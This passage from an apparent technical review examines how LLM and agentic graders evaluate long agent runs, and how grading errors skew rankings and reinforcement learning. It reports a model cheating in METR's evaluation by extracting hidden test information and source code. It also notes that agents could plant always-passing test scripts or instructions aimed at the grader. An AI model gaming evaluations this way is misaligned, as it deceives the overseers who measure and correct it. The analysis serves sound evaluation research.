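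The results may also not carry over to other code. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which reviews earlier work on grading code, concludes that verdicts depend heavily on the model, task format and prompt wording.

### Faults that separate checks miss

Grading each requirement separately assumes that a product is good if each of its parts is good. Starace and colleagues designed the PaperBench rubrics on this assumption, so that meeting all the parts of a goal means meeting the goal. The assumption can fail for software. Suppose one function correctly calculates a price in cents, and another correctly prints a price in euros. Each meets its own criterion, but if the program passes the first function's result directly to the second, it will print the price of a €12 book as €1,200.

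A criterion can cover this kind of interaction only if someone thinks of it in advance. REFLECT showed a similar limit for reports, where graders were better at noticing some faults when they read the whole document. Running the complete program can also reveal faults between its parts if the run includes the failing case.

Other requirements are missing because nobody wrote them down. A request to fix a bug rarely says that the patch should follow the project's naming conventions or avoid duplicating existing code, yet maintainers reject patches that don't. Developers can add these expectations to a rubric, but some are hard to express as yes/no questions. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depended on personal preference, combined several conditions or lacked evidence, because annotators couldn't label them consistently. The accuracy figures from RuVerBench therefore apply to requirements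 that someone has already stated clearly.

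## Graders that investigate with tools

A grader without tools can use only the material in its prompt. If an agent writes that it applied a search filter, and nothing in the prompt shows whether it did, the grader can't check. An agentic grader can open the page, query the database or run the code before giving a verdict.

### What counts as an agentic grader

In January 2026, You and colleagues described agentic graders loosely, by capabilities such as planning, memory and tool use. In the November version of their survey, they set a stricter test, requiring the grader to carry out at least one checking operation and use the result in a later check or in its verdict. The operation can obtain evidence, test a particular claim or requirement, or reconsider a judgement in light of another check's result.

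They describe the process as a loop:

1. The grader starts turn t with a state sₜ, which contains the work to be graded and everything the grader has found so far.
2. It chooses a checking action, aₜ ∼ π(· | sₜ), such as opening a file. The policy π is its way of choosing.
3. The action returns a result, oₜ = Ω(aₜ), such as the file's contents.
4. The grader adds the result to its state, sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), and either continues or stops.
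5. When it stops, it turns the final state into a verdict, ŷ = g(final state).

The policy can be a fixed checklist, a plan made for each case, or a free choice based on the latest result. A procedure that always runs the tests and gives the output to a model therefore qualifies, even though the model doesn't choose which checks to run.

Scoring the same work ten times and taking a majority vote does not make a grader agentic, because the grader never checks anything new. Using ten different personas or writing a plan without carrying it out doesn't change this. PaperBench's grader is arguably agentic by this test, since software runs the agent's code first and the grader uses the log. OSWorld-Pro's final grader is not, because it reads a whole run in one request.

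A debate between models qualifies if one model reconsiders its verdict after reading another's reasons, but only tools can bring in evidence from outside the prompt. You et al. counted the tools in 34 graders and found that tools for running code and searching were the most common.

### Grading a repaired data pipeline

Suppose a shop has a nightly job that copies 10,000 sales records into a database, and the job has started to crash. An agent edits the job's script and reports that it has fixed the problem. Near the end of its long transcript, the agent runs the job, and it finishes without an error message.

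A plain grader reads the transcript and passes the run because the edit, the clean finish and the agent's confident summary all suggest success.

An agentic grader could proceed as follows:

1. It turns the claim into things it can test: the job finishes, and every record arrives.
2. It runs the old script on a copy of the data and confirms that it crashes. If the old script also finished, a clean finish by the new one would prove nothing.
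3. It runs the new script on the same copy. The job finishes, but the database contains only 9,640 records.
4. It looks up the 360 missing records and finds that all of them have dates with the day before the month.
5. It opens the part of the script that reads dates. The agent's edit skips any record whose date the script can't read.

The grader marks the run as failed. It chose steps 4 and 5 based on what it found in step 3, which it could not have done with only a fixed checklist.

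The edit in the transcript was evidence too, but a reader would have to notice the line, realise that it discards records, and guess whether any records have such dates. A grader that runs the job can count the discarded records.

The outcome depends on the list in step 1. A grader that tested only whether the job finishes would have passed the run, and with more confidence than the plain grader. The final database also can't be used to check whether the agent deleted a backup without permission, so the grader still needs the transcript to judge conduct.

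### How investigation could get around length

The pipeline grader would run the same checks whether the agent took 10 steps or 300. Its workload depends on how many claims it has to test and how much evidence each needs. To check the agent's conduct, for example, it could search a long transcript for commands that delete files and read only the matches.

Searching a transcript works when the grader knows what to look for. A search for delete commands will miss an agent that destroyed a backup by overwriting it. Keyword searches also can't find what a report leaves out, or two distant passages that contradict each other. To confirm that nothing went wrong in a run, a grader has to read all of it or use searches broad enough to catch every kind of fault.

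### The original proposal

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea and tested it on software development. Its benchmark, DevAI, has 55 tasks in which an agent builds a small AI application, such as a script that hides text in images. The tasks have 365 requirements in total, some of which depend on others. For example, an agent can't save the images at the right resolution until it has a script that makes them.

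Three coding agents attempted every task. Three experts then spent about 58 hours checking every requirement and another 28.5 hours debating until they agreed. Zhuge and colleagues used this consensus as the reference label.

They designed the grader with eight modules and tested which ones helped. The table shows the grader's agreement with the experts on the work of one agent, OpenHands, as they added modules one at a time.

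| Module | What it does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Decides whether the work meets a requirement | 65.0% agreement by itself |
| Graph | Maps the project's files and how they depend on each other | Raised agreement to 76.0% |
| Read | Opens files, including images and videos | Raised agreement to 82.2% |
| Locate | Finds the files that a requirement refers to | Raised agreement to 90.4% |
| Retrieve | Finds relevant passages in long texts, such as trajectories | No gain here (90.2%), but useful for the other two agents |
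| Search | Finds relevant pieces of code | Little use, since the projects had only hundreds of lines |
| Planning | Chooses the next action | Unstable |
| Memory | Stores earlier verdicts for later use | Harmful, since one wrong verdict led to others |

The best version left out the last three modules. The useful modules mainly helped the grader find and open the right files, and the grader worked better without the ones that gave it more freedom. The finding about search may not apply to larger projects, where relevant code is harder to find.

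Zhuge and colleagues compared this grader with a plain one, both with and without the agents' trajectories. The table also shows how often a grader that rejected every requirement would agree with the experts' consensus.

| Agent that did the work | Rejecting everything | Plain, no trajectory | Agentic, no trajectory | Plain, with trajectory | Agentic, with trajectory | Average single expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
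| MetaGPT | 78% | 84% | 89% | 69% | 92% | 89% |
| GPT-Pilot | 55% | 65% | 84% | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| OpenHands | 57% | 60% | 90% | 71% | 90% | 86% |

Without trajectories, the plain grader was only 3 to 10 points better than rejecting everything. Adding the trajectory lowered the plain grader's agreement on MetaGPT's work by 15 points but slightly raised the agentic grader's. This is one of the few direct signs that a long record can help a grader that selects its evidence while harming one that reads it all. But the plain grader improved with the trajectory on the other two agents' work.

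When given trajectories, the agentic grader agreed with the consensus more often than the average expert did. One expert still agreed with it more often than the grader on two of the three agents, and a majority vote of the experts reached 94% to 95% agreement on all three.

The full evaluation cost about $31 in model fees and took two hours. The experts' 86.5 hours would have cost about $1,300 at the $15 an hour that Zhuge and colleagues assumed, a low rate for specialists.

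### AJ-Bench

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agentic graders on a wider range of work, with 155 tasks and 516 runs in three domains: searching the web, managing files and databases, and using office software through a graphical interface. In one example, an agent gives 9 August 2025 as the date of a technical report's latest version. A grader without tools can't confirm the date. A grader with a browser opens the report's page, finds that the date is 19 September, and rejects the answer.

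For files, databases and office software, Shi and colleagues repeat the agent's recorded actions on a fresh system so the grader can inspect the result. Checking scripts produced the labels for these tasks, and people then reviewed them. For search tasks, the graders judge individual items in an answer. People labelled the items for deep searches, which require several linked steps. Six models voted on the labels for wide searches, which collect many facts, so those labels may contain the same mistakes as the graders' judgments.

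Shi and colleagues report F1 scores averaged over seven types of task. GPT-5 mini's score rose from 59.0% to 72.4% with tools, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5% to 77.3%. But a lenient grader can score well on F1 when about half the runs succeed. Based on the published error rates, a grader that passed everything would average about 67%, and only four of the 13 plain graders clearly beat that. The table therefore gives balanced accuracy, calculated from the same error rates.

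| Type of task | Runs | GPT-5 mini, plain → tools | DeepSeek, plain → tools | DeepSeek's false acceptance rate, plain → tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 27 | 62% → 71% | 63% → 71% | 44% → 41% |
| Deep search | 156 | 62% → 68% | 65% → 73% | 21% → 36% |
| Files | 129 | 62% → 68% | 60% → 71% | 50% → 49% |
| Databases | 100 | 64% → 68% | 59% → 69% | 70% → 57% |
| Presentations | 42 | 60% → 78% | 67% → 84% | 11% → 11% |
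| Text documents | 24 | 53% → 72% | 68% → 78% | 39% → 28% |
| Spreadsheets | 38 | 64% → 83% | 69% → 80% | 33% → 19% |

Tools improved balanced accuracy for both models on every type of task, by an average of 12 points for GPT-5 mini and 11 for DeepSeek. GPT-5 mini gained the most on office tasks, where the agent's text may contain little information about a document's final state.

DeepSeek's gains on files came almost entirely from recognising more of the successful runs, with recall rising from 70% to 91%. It still passed about half of the failed runs. In deep search, it passed more wrong items with tools than without. A team that wants to keep bad runs out of its training data would therefore get much less from these tools than the average gain suggests.

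One likely reason is that showing a run passed takes more evidence than showing it failed. A run fails if it breaks a single requirement, so a grader that confirms five of six requirements and misses a violation of the sixth will pass a failed run. Each successful check may also make the grader more confident.

The benefit also depends on the model and the software around it. Shi and colleagues tested four more models on three types of task, and tools raised the F1 score in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on file tasks fell from 69.8% to 62.7%. When they rebuilt the grader with ReAct, a common design in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action, GPT-5 mini's score on wide searches fell to 51.1%, below the 60.8% it scored without tools.

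A stronger grader without tools can also outscore a weaker one with them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1% without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with tools.

The results on office tasks are uncertain because there are few runs. The published 95% confidence intervals measure only how much the score varied across three repeats of the same runs. For DeepSeek with tools on presentations, that interval is already 67% to 99%, and a different set of 42 runs could move the score further.

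### More turns, more thinking and more evidence

Shi and colleagues varied DeepSeek's turn limit from 1 to 32 on files and office tasks. Its scores rose as the limit increased, with the largest gains at small limits. Longer investigations helped most with presentations and text documents.

More reasoning had no consistent effect. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 72.4% at low reasoning effort, 76.0% at medium and 73.8% at high, while turning on reasoning left DeepSeek's score almost unchanged.

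Extra evidence sometimes made graders worse. On text documents, GPT-5 mini scored 72.2% with a text outline of the screen, 76.9% with a screenshot, and only 54.5% with both. Gemini 3 Flash also did worst with both. On spreadsheets, however, both models did best with the two views together. The text-document test has only 24 runs, but Lù and colleagues found a similar pattern in web agents, where adding a second view of the final page could make a grader less precise.

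Most remaining errors happened after the grader had obtained evidence. DeepSeek without reasoning misread the tool's output or drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence in 78% to 100% of its errors, depending on the type of task. It failed to make a necessary tool call in at most 22% of them.

Two cases show how this happens. In the first, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder. The grader compared the files, found seven pairs of duplicates, and confirmed that one file from each pair was still in its original place. It noted that, read strictly, the task required moving both files, but decided that the agent's looser reading was defensible.

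In the second case, an agent was supposed to find and rename a file but never did. The grader searched for the new filename, found nothing and wrote that the agent had not created the file, but the recorded verdict was a pass. The grader may have run out of tokens before giving its verdict, or the software may have read the wrong part of its output.

### When the prompt already contains the evidence

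Tools help less when everything the grader needs is already in its prompt. You et al. compared five agentic graders with three ordinary reasoning graders on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which use pairs of short answers. They copied published scores where they could and ran the remaining tests themselves.

The best agentic grader was TIR-Judge. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* introduces this grader, which learns through reinforcement learning to run Python code while grading. On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge scored 83.7% and the best ordinary grader scored 73.9%. The other four agentic graders scored below all three ordinary ones on that benchmark. On JudgeBench, TIR-Judge scored 66.7% and the best ordinary grader scored 67.7%.

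These graders differ in their underlying models and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tools, but it shows that an agentic design doesn't guarantee better verdicts. Running code can check a calculation, but much of the difference between two chat answers is a matter of judgement, which can't be looked up with a tool.

### Training a grader to search

A grader can learn during training to search long material. *LRBench and Judge-R1* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set of more than 100,000 examples of long-context reasoning from medicine, law and academic review. The labels show whether the reasoning violates any of six principles: logical correctness, factual consistency, fairness, grounding in evidence, helpfulness and harmlessness.

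Zhao and colleagues argue that people can miss subtle flaws in long chains of reasoning, and that tests that check only the final answer don't assess the reasoning behind it. They found that leading graders also struggle to spot such flaws in long contexts.

Zhao and colleagues built their own grader, Judge-R1, which combines reinforcement learning with search over several turns. They report that it consistently beat single-turn graders across all three fields and all six principles. This result supports searching long material instead of judging it in one pass, although the advantage could come from the training, the searches or the extra turns.

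### Creating the situation to be graded

However thoroughly a grader searches a recorded run, it won't find evidence of behaviour in situations that never came up. If no one insults a simulated character, for example, the record can't show how the character handles conflict.

In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) address this by putting the grader into the simulation. They tested it in a life-simulation game, where the grader plays one member of a family of five and creates situations that test the others. To check whether a character follows through on requests, the grader might ask for a coffee and watch whether the character agrees and then fetches it.

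For each criterion, the grader looks up the characters' roles and recent history, plans a situation, acts it out and observes the response. It then either gives a verdict or tries a different approach. Its inspection tools are read-only, so it can influence the game only by talking and acting as any other character would.

Ryu and colleagues used 32 criteria, three types of character software and three repeats of each. They compared the online grader with two graders that worked from recorded sessions. One of these two could search the record. All three graders used GPT-5.4-mini and could answer "pass", "fail" or "insufficient evidence".

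| Grader | Gave a pass or fail | Matched human label | True passes identified | True failures identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the record | 56% | 33% | 64% | 8% |
| Searches the record | 54% | 40% | 51% | 32% |
| Takes part in the game | 92% | 70% | 82% | 60% |

Searching the record didn't increase the number of verdicts, because the record often didn't contain the evidence. The online grader's advantage was greatest on criteria about conflict, where it matched the human labels 96% of the time, compared with 17% for the other two graders.

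The gap in agreement overstates the difference in judgement because Ryu and colleagues count "insufficient evidence" as a mismatch, even though it is a reasonable answer when the record contains no relevant event. The online grader made errors too, missing 57 of 144 true failures. It withheld a verdict in only about 23 cases overall, so it must have wrongly passed at least 34 of those failures, or nearly a quarter of the 144. It was weakest on memory criteria, where it matched a third of the human labels.

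An online grader also changes the run it grades. If it provokes a character clumsily, it may record a failure that ordinary players would never see, and two graders may test the same criterion with situations of different difficulty. A fixed set of opening situations would make the scores easier to compare but would limit how much the grader could adapt to each character.

### The grader's own run can become long

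An agentic grader produces its own transcript, which could grow long enough that the grader overlooks evidence in the middle, just as a plain grader can when reading the agent's transcript. Suppose each turn returns 2,000 tokens of evidence and the grader keeps all of it. After 32 turns it has 64,000 tokens, more than the average coding transcript in RuVerBench. If it rereads the full history at every turn, it processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 32), or about 1.06 million tokens in total.

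Early errors can also spread. Zhuge and colleagues removed the memory module for this reason, since one wrong verdict influenced the next.

A grader can limit this by checking each requirement in a fresh context and keeping only the result and the evidence for it. In the pipeline example, it needs to keep the count of 9,640 records, not the job's full output. Shi and colleagues' web graders similarly use the same model to summarise long pages before grading, but summarising brings back the risk of omitting the decisive detail.

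DeepSeek's scores in AJ-Bench kept improving up to 32 turns, so the evidence so far doesn't show that longer investigations do harm. The test didn't go far enough to show where the improvement stops. However, the high share of misread outputs suggests that gathering more evidence won't fix most errors.

### When the environment changes

A grader that inspects a website or database may see something different from what the agent saw. In the technical report example, a new version could appear the day after the agent answered. The grader would then find a later date and reject an answer that was correct when the agent gave it.

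A grader's checks can also alter the evidence. If the pipeline grader ran the job on the live database, the job might add every record a second time, and the grader's next check would find duplicates the agent hadn't caused. Other jobs send emails or charge customers when they run.

Working on a saved copy solves much of this, though the copy may lack outside services that the real job depends on. Shi and colleagues rebuilt each run's final state in an independent environment and excluded time-sensitive searches and office tasks with unstable screens. Their results therefore show how well agentic graders work when the environment is reproducible. Accuracy may be lower in ordinary use, which can include the kinds of tasks they excluded.

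The agent being graded may also have changed the environment that the grader inspects. It could leave a test script that always reports success, or a file with instructions addressed to the grader. You et al. list injected instructions like these, misuse of tools and unintended side effects among the open problems. A grader can reduce the risk by writing its own tests and running them on a clean machine with limited permissions, but these precautions also limit what it can investigate.

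### Shared blind spots

A grader built on the same model as the agent may misinterpret a task in the same way. If both read the date 03/04 as 4 March when the shop writes the day first, the grader may run the repaired pipeline, check its dates against that misreading, and pass the work.

The counterargument is that a tool's output doesn't depend on the model's judgment. If records are missing, a record count will be too low whichever model runs the query. This protects against false claims about results, but the model still chooses what to check and how to interpret the output.

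In one AJ-Bench case, an agent had to fix a bug in a neural network where one layer expected 256 inputs but received 512. The agent added an unrelated line elsewhere. The grader read the whole file but never checked the faulty layer, because the agent's edit led it to spend most of its effort tracing the effects of the new line. Running the network on sample data would probably have produced an obvious error.

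Shi and colleagues deliberately used runs from several models, so AJ-Bench can't show how much worse a grader does on work by its own model. Measuring that would require several models to grade the same set of runs, including runs by each of them.

### Cost and extra compute

Agentic graders take longer and often cost more. Zhuge and colleagues' agentic grader took 118 minutes, compared with 11 for the plain one. This delay matters when training can't continue until the grades arrive. Shi and colleagues tested 13 plain graders on the full benchmark but only two with tools, because of the expense.

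Any improvement in the verdicts may come from the extra work rather than the tools themselves. A grader without tools might do just as well if it could spend the same number of tokens on reasoning or repeated votes.

Zhuge and colleagues' experiment comes closest to an equal-cost comparison. Their agentic grader cost $30.58, and the plain one cost almost as much, $29.63, because it couldn't select files and therefore read a lot of irrelevant material. The agentic grader's agreement with the experts was between 4 and 30 points higher. Similar fees don't necessarily mean similar computation, though, since providers charge different rates for reading and writing. The experiment is also two years old and used small projects.

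AJ-Bench compares each model with and without tools, but doesn't give both versions the same computation budget. Two findings suggest that computation alone doesn't explain the gains from tools, which averaged 11 and 12 points. With tools, GPT-5 mini improved by at most 3.6 points when it used more reasoning effort. In RuVerBench, taking the majority of three votes improved plain graders by at most 3.3 points on coding transcripts. But RuVerBench used different models and tasks, and the test of reasoning effort didn't include graders without tools.

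A fair test would use the same model as a grader in three ways, with the same token budget for each. The first grader would vote repeatedly on the transcript, the second would investigate with tools, and the third would read the transcript together with evidence that another grader had already collected. If the second and third did equally well and both beat the first, the gain would come from the evidence, and letting a grader choose its own checks would add little.

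### Missing results by length

None of these experiments shows whether tools protect a grader from the effects of length. Zhuge and colleagues break down their results by the agent that did the work, Ryu and colleagues by type of criterion, and Shi and colleagues by type of task, model and number of grading turns. When choosing office runs, Shi and colleagues included long successes and short failures so that a grader couldn't use length as a clue, but they don't compare accuracy on long and short runs.

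Researchers could also test these graders by adding the same material around a clean run and a faulty one, if the task has a final state that the grader can inspect. For the pipeline, they could lengthen both transcripts from 5,000 to 500,000 tokens without changing the scripts or databases. A grader that relies on running the pipeline should be equally accurate at every length. If its accuracy fell, the transcript would still be affecting which checks it chose or how it interpreted the results.

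## What grading errors do to rankings and training

Agents usually succeed less often on long tasks than on short ones, so even if a grader's error rates stay the same, a smaller share of its passes on long tasks are correct.

### Accepting runs when few succeed

Let s be the share of runs that truly succeed, r the grader's recall and f its false acceptance rate. Out of all runs, the grader accepts a share sr that are good and a share (1 − s)f that are bad. The share of accepted runs that are good is therefore:

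sr / (sr + (1 − s)f)

The table shows results for a grader with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, whose balanced accuracy is 90% in every row. The last two columns are for a developer who makes 16 attempts at a task and picks one at random from those the grader accepts, or from all 16 if it accepts none.

| Runs that truly succeed | Accepted runs that are good | Accepted out of 10,000 runs | Picked attempt is good | At least one of 16 attempts is good |
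|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 4,500 good, 500 bad | 90% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 50% | 900 good, 900 bad | 48% | 81% |
| 2% | 16% | 180 good, 980 bad | 13% | 28% |

If only 2% of runs succeed, a developer who uses this grader to filter training data would get mostly failures. Better recall would barely help, since even if the grader accepted every successful run (r = 1), only 17% of the accepted runs would be successes. To raise that share to 90%, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.2%.

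If two graders' errors were independent, requiring both to accept each run would help. At a 2% success rate, 62% of the accepted runs would be good, although the pair would reject 19% of the good runs. Peng and colleagues found that different models make some of the same errors, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

The developer also can't solve the problem by making more attempts, because the chance of picking a good run can't exceed the share of accepted runs that are good.

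A grader that gives each run a score can do better than one that only accepts or rejects, but a single inflated score can make it choose a failed run. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained graders to read a coding agent's transcript and estimate the chance that the agent had fixed the bug. Using their final grader to choose among 32 attempts per problem raised Qwen3-Coder-Max's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6%. Graders trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes made worse choices as the number of attempts grew. Each extra attempt was another chance for a failed run to score too high.

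Transcript length also mattered directly. Increasing the grader's context window from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens raised the share of transcripts it could score from 12.5% to 100%, and the success rate from its choices rose from 67.4% to 74.4%.

### Comparing agents

When a grader scores a benchmark, an agent's measured success rate is the share of its runs that the grader accepts:

sr + (1 − s)f = f + (r − f)s

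With r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, an agent that truly succeeds in 2% of runs scores 11.6%, and one that succeeds in 4% scores 13.2%. The order is right, but the difference shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.6 and is harder to detect. Each agent would need about 3,400 runs for the difference to be twice its standard error, compared with about 580 with perfect labels.

The order can also reverse if the grader is more lenient with one agent. Suppose the weaker agent writes more convincing summaries, so the grader accepts 13% of its failures instead of 10%. That agent would then score 14.5% and rank first. Lù and colleagues' GPT-4o grader made this kind of reversal when it graded two web agents.

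*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well graders rank agents that operate Android phones. Its test set, Mobile-JudgeBench, has 931 runs by four agents on 289 tasks, which come from six existing benchmarks and cover 68 apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each run. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Just over half of the runs (492) succeeded.

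The researchers ran each of six grading methods on five models, which made 30 graders. They adapted five of the methods from existing benchmarks and wrote the sixth, a simple prompt that gives the grader the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots but not the agent's reasoning.

Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, with the simple prompt on Gemini 3 Flash scoring highest. The same prompt was the best method on GPT-5 mini and Qwen2.5-VL, and within 1.2 points of the best on the other two models. More screenshots didn't always help. GPT-5 mini was 91.2% accurate with 16 larger screenshots and 86.6% accurate with 192 tiny ones, at about the same cost.

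Even the best grader accepted about 15% of failed runs, based on its published precision and recall. The weakest agent in the test succeeded in only 13.7% of its runs on one benchmark. If the grader had the same error rates on those runs, only about half of the ones it accepted would be real successes.

Wang and colleagues ranked 24 entries, each consisting of one agent on one benchmark, by each grader's verdicts and by the human labels. They compared each grader's ranking with the human one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical. The best graders reached 0.97 and the worst 0.69. Some entries were as many as 13 places away from their position in the human ranking.

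More accurate graders generally produced better rankings. Across the 30 graders, ranking quality had a correlation of 0.90 with F1 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.92), 0.89 with accuracy and 0.87 with balanced accuracy. Its correlation with precision was 0.00 (−0.23 to 0.30).

False acceptances can still harm rankings. Many of the graders with high precision achieved it by rejecting a lot of good runs. One had a precision of 92.3% but recognised only 63.8% of the successes, and the missed successes distorted its estimates too.

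Accuracy also doesn't fully determine how well a grader ranks. SPA-Bench's method running on Qwen accepted 40% of failures and overstated success rates, but its ranking correlation was 0.92. AndroidArena's method running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 7% of failures and had nearly the same accuracy, but its correlation was 0.69. Their r − f values were also close, at about 0.58 and 0.60. If each grader's error rates had been the same for every entry, both would have preserved the order apart from sampling noise, so a likely reason for the difference is that error rates vary between agents and benchmarks.

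Ranking agents on a real leaderboard may be harder than ranking the 24 entries in this test. Their true success rates range from 13.7% to 88.6%, and a grader gets credit for detecting that one benchmark is harder than another. A leaderboard usually compares agents on the same tasks, and the top agents may be only a few points apart. The test's runs are also fairly short, since only 12 of the 931 had more than 48 screenshots.

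Changing the grading method often didn't correct a grading model's errors. Wang and colleagues looked for runs that at least four of the five adapted methods misjudged. With GPT-5 mini as the grading model, they found 48 such runs, of which 30 were successes that the graders rejected, often because they relied too much on the last screenshot. With Qwen they found 78, of which 71 were failures that the graders accepted, many of them runs where the agent had ignored a condition or done only part of the task. A benchmark that changes its grading model could therefore change every agent's score, and by different amounts.

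### How to count a run that broke the rules

Deciding which runs deserve credit can affect a long-task result more than anything else. METR (2026) faced such a decision in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

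METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated 50% time horizon depended on how METR counted those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
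| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. With a doubling time of three and a half months, that equals 16 months of progress.

Whether cheating counts as success also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol ranks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

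None of the three treatments shows what the model could have done honestly. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task without cheating. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

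METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, it believes the model's software and research abilities are not far beyond those of other leading models.

Better reading of transcripts could help METR find more of the cheating, but METR would still have to decide how to count it. There is little data on long tasks, so a few undetected cheating runs could change the estimate considerably.

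### Training when errors are random

Suppose an agent in training gets a reward of 1 for each run the grader accepts and 0 for each run it rejects. The average reward is then the measured success rate, f + (r − f)s. If r and f stay constant whatever the agent does, raising the true success rate by 10 points raises the average reward by 10 × (r − f) points, or 8 points when r = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The reward rises less than it would with a perfect grader, but it still rises with true success as long as r is greater than f.

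*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how grading errors affect GRPO, a common training method in which a model makes several attempts at each task. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by σ, the standard deviation of the grader's rewards. The paper shows that the average gap between good and bad attempts is then (r − f)/σ, where r and f are the grader's average rewards for good and bad attempts. In the paper's model, random errors slow training but don't change where it ends up, unless r falls to f or below.

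One experiment tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python. Accuracy on new problems rose when r was greater than f and fell when r was smaller. The tasks required a single answer, so the experiment doesn't cover long agent runs.

Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when r − f is 0.5, where r is the share of good attempts the grader passes and f is the share of bad attempts it passes. But their formula implies that the slowdown also depends on how often the agent succeeds. With r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the gap in training signal between good and bad attempts is 80% as large as with a perfect grader if the agent succeeds half the time, 62% if it succeeds 10% of the time, and 35% if it succeeds 2% of the time.

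For example, when an agent succeeds on 2% of attempts, only 15% of groups of eight attempts contain a real success. In another 48% of groups, every attempt fails but the grader wrongly accepts at least one, so the training step reinforces a failure. If the errors are random, these steps tend to cancel out over many groups, but that takes more training.

A developer can estimate r and f from labelled runs and replace each reward R with (R − f)/(r − f). The average corrected reward then equals the true success rate. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, using a small Qwen model that graded each run from the task description and the final screenshot. The table shows the success rates of agents trained separately for each operating system.

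| Benchmark | Before training | Raw rewards | Corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The raw rewards improved the agent on all three benchmarks despite the grader's errors. It is less clear why the correction improved it further. For each operating system, the correction subtracts one fixed number from every reward and divides the result by another, so accepted runs still get more than rejected ones. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that this doesn't change the direction of training on average. The further gain may come from the larger scale of the rewards, which can affect training, or from chance differences between training runs.

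The correction also assumes that r and f stay the same during training. They may change as the agent improves and reaches screens that weren't in the labelled runs.

### Training on coding and phone tasks

Shum and colleagues found that a grader can be good at picking the best of several attempts but bad for training. Two of their early graders improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training with one as the reward produced steady improvement, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed.

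The second grader was worse at separating good runs from bad ones across the full range of scores, and its scores poorly predicted the chance of success. A grader used to pick the best attempt only has to rank one good run first, but in training, the scores of all the other runs also affect the agent.

Shum and colleagues compared several rewards for training a 30-billion-parameter coding agent, some of which used their better grader. The agent solved 51.8% of SWE-bench Verified problems when trained with automated tests alone and 54.8% when trained with both the tests and the grader, a difference of 15 of 500 problems. On four other coding benchmarks, training with the grader alone worked about as well as training with the tests alone. Training with a poorly calibrated grader worked much worse, and the agent scored 15.0% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 31.3% when trained with the better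 grader.

The combined reward limits the damage from grading errors. It adds the grader's score, between 0 and 1, to a base of 1 if the tests pass and 0 or less if they don't. The grader can reorder passing runs, but it can't rank a failing run above a passing one.

Program checks also gave better results than model graders on phone tasks. *GSAR* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) gave a grader a screenshot of a successfully completed task, with the important elements marked. This raised a Qwen grader's accuracy to 92.1%, compared with 76.8% for StepCritic, an existing method without such a reference. StepCritic accepted many failures, so its training rewards were too high, and agents trained on them did worse.

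On AndroidWorld, an agent's success rate rose from 26.7% to 30.2% with Zhang and colleagues' grader and to 32.8% with the benchmark's own rules. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, so these rates correspond to 31, 35 and 38 successes. The theory predicts a smaller gain with the grader, but a difference of three tasks is too small to show how much the grader's errors reduced the gain.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the simple prompt from Mobile-JudgeBench. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on AndroidWorld's easy tasks using rewards from four sources, allowing at most 20 actions per run. They tested each trained agent with the benchmark's rules. The table gives each reward source's accuracy on the AndroidWorld runs in Mobile-JudgeBench and each trained agent's success rate.

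| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Easy tasks, best checkpoint | All tasks, best checkpoint | All tasks, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's rules | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

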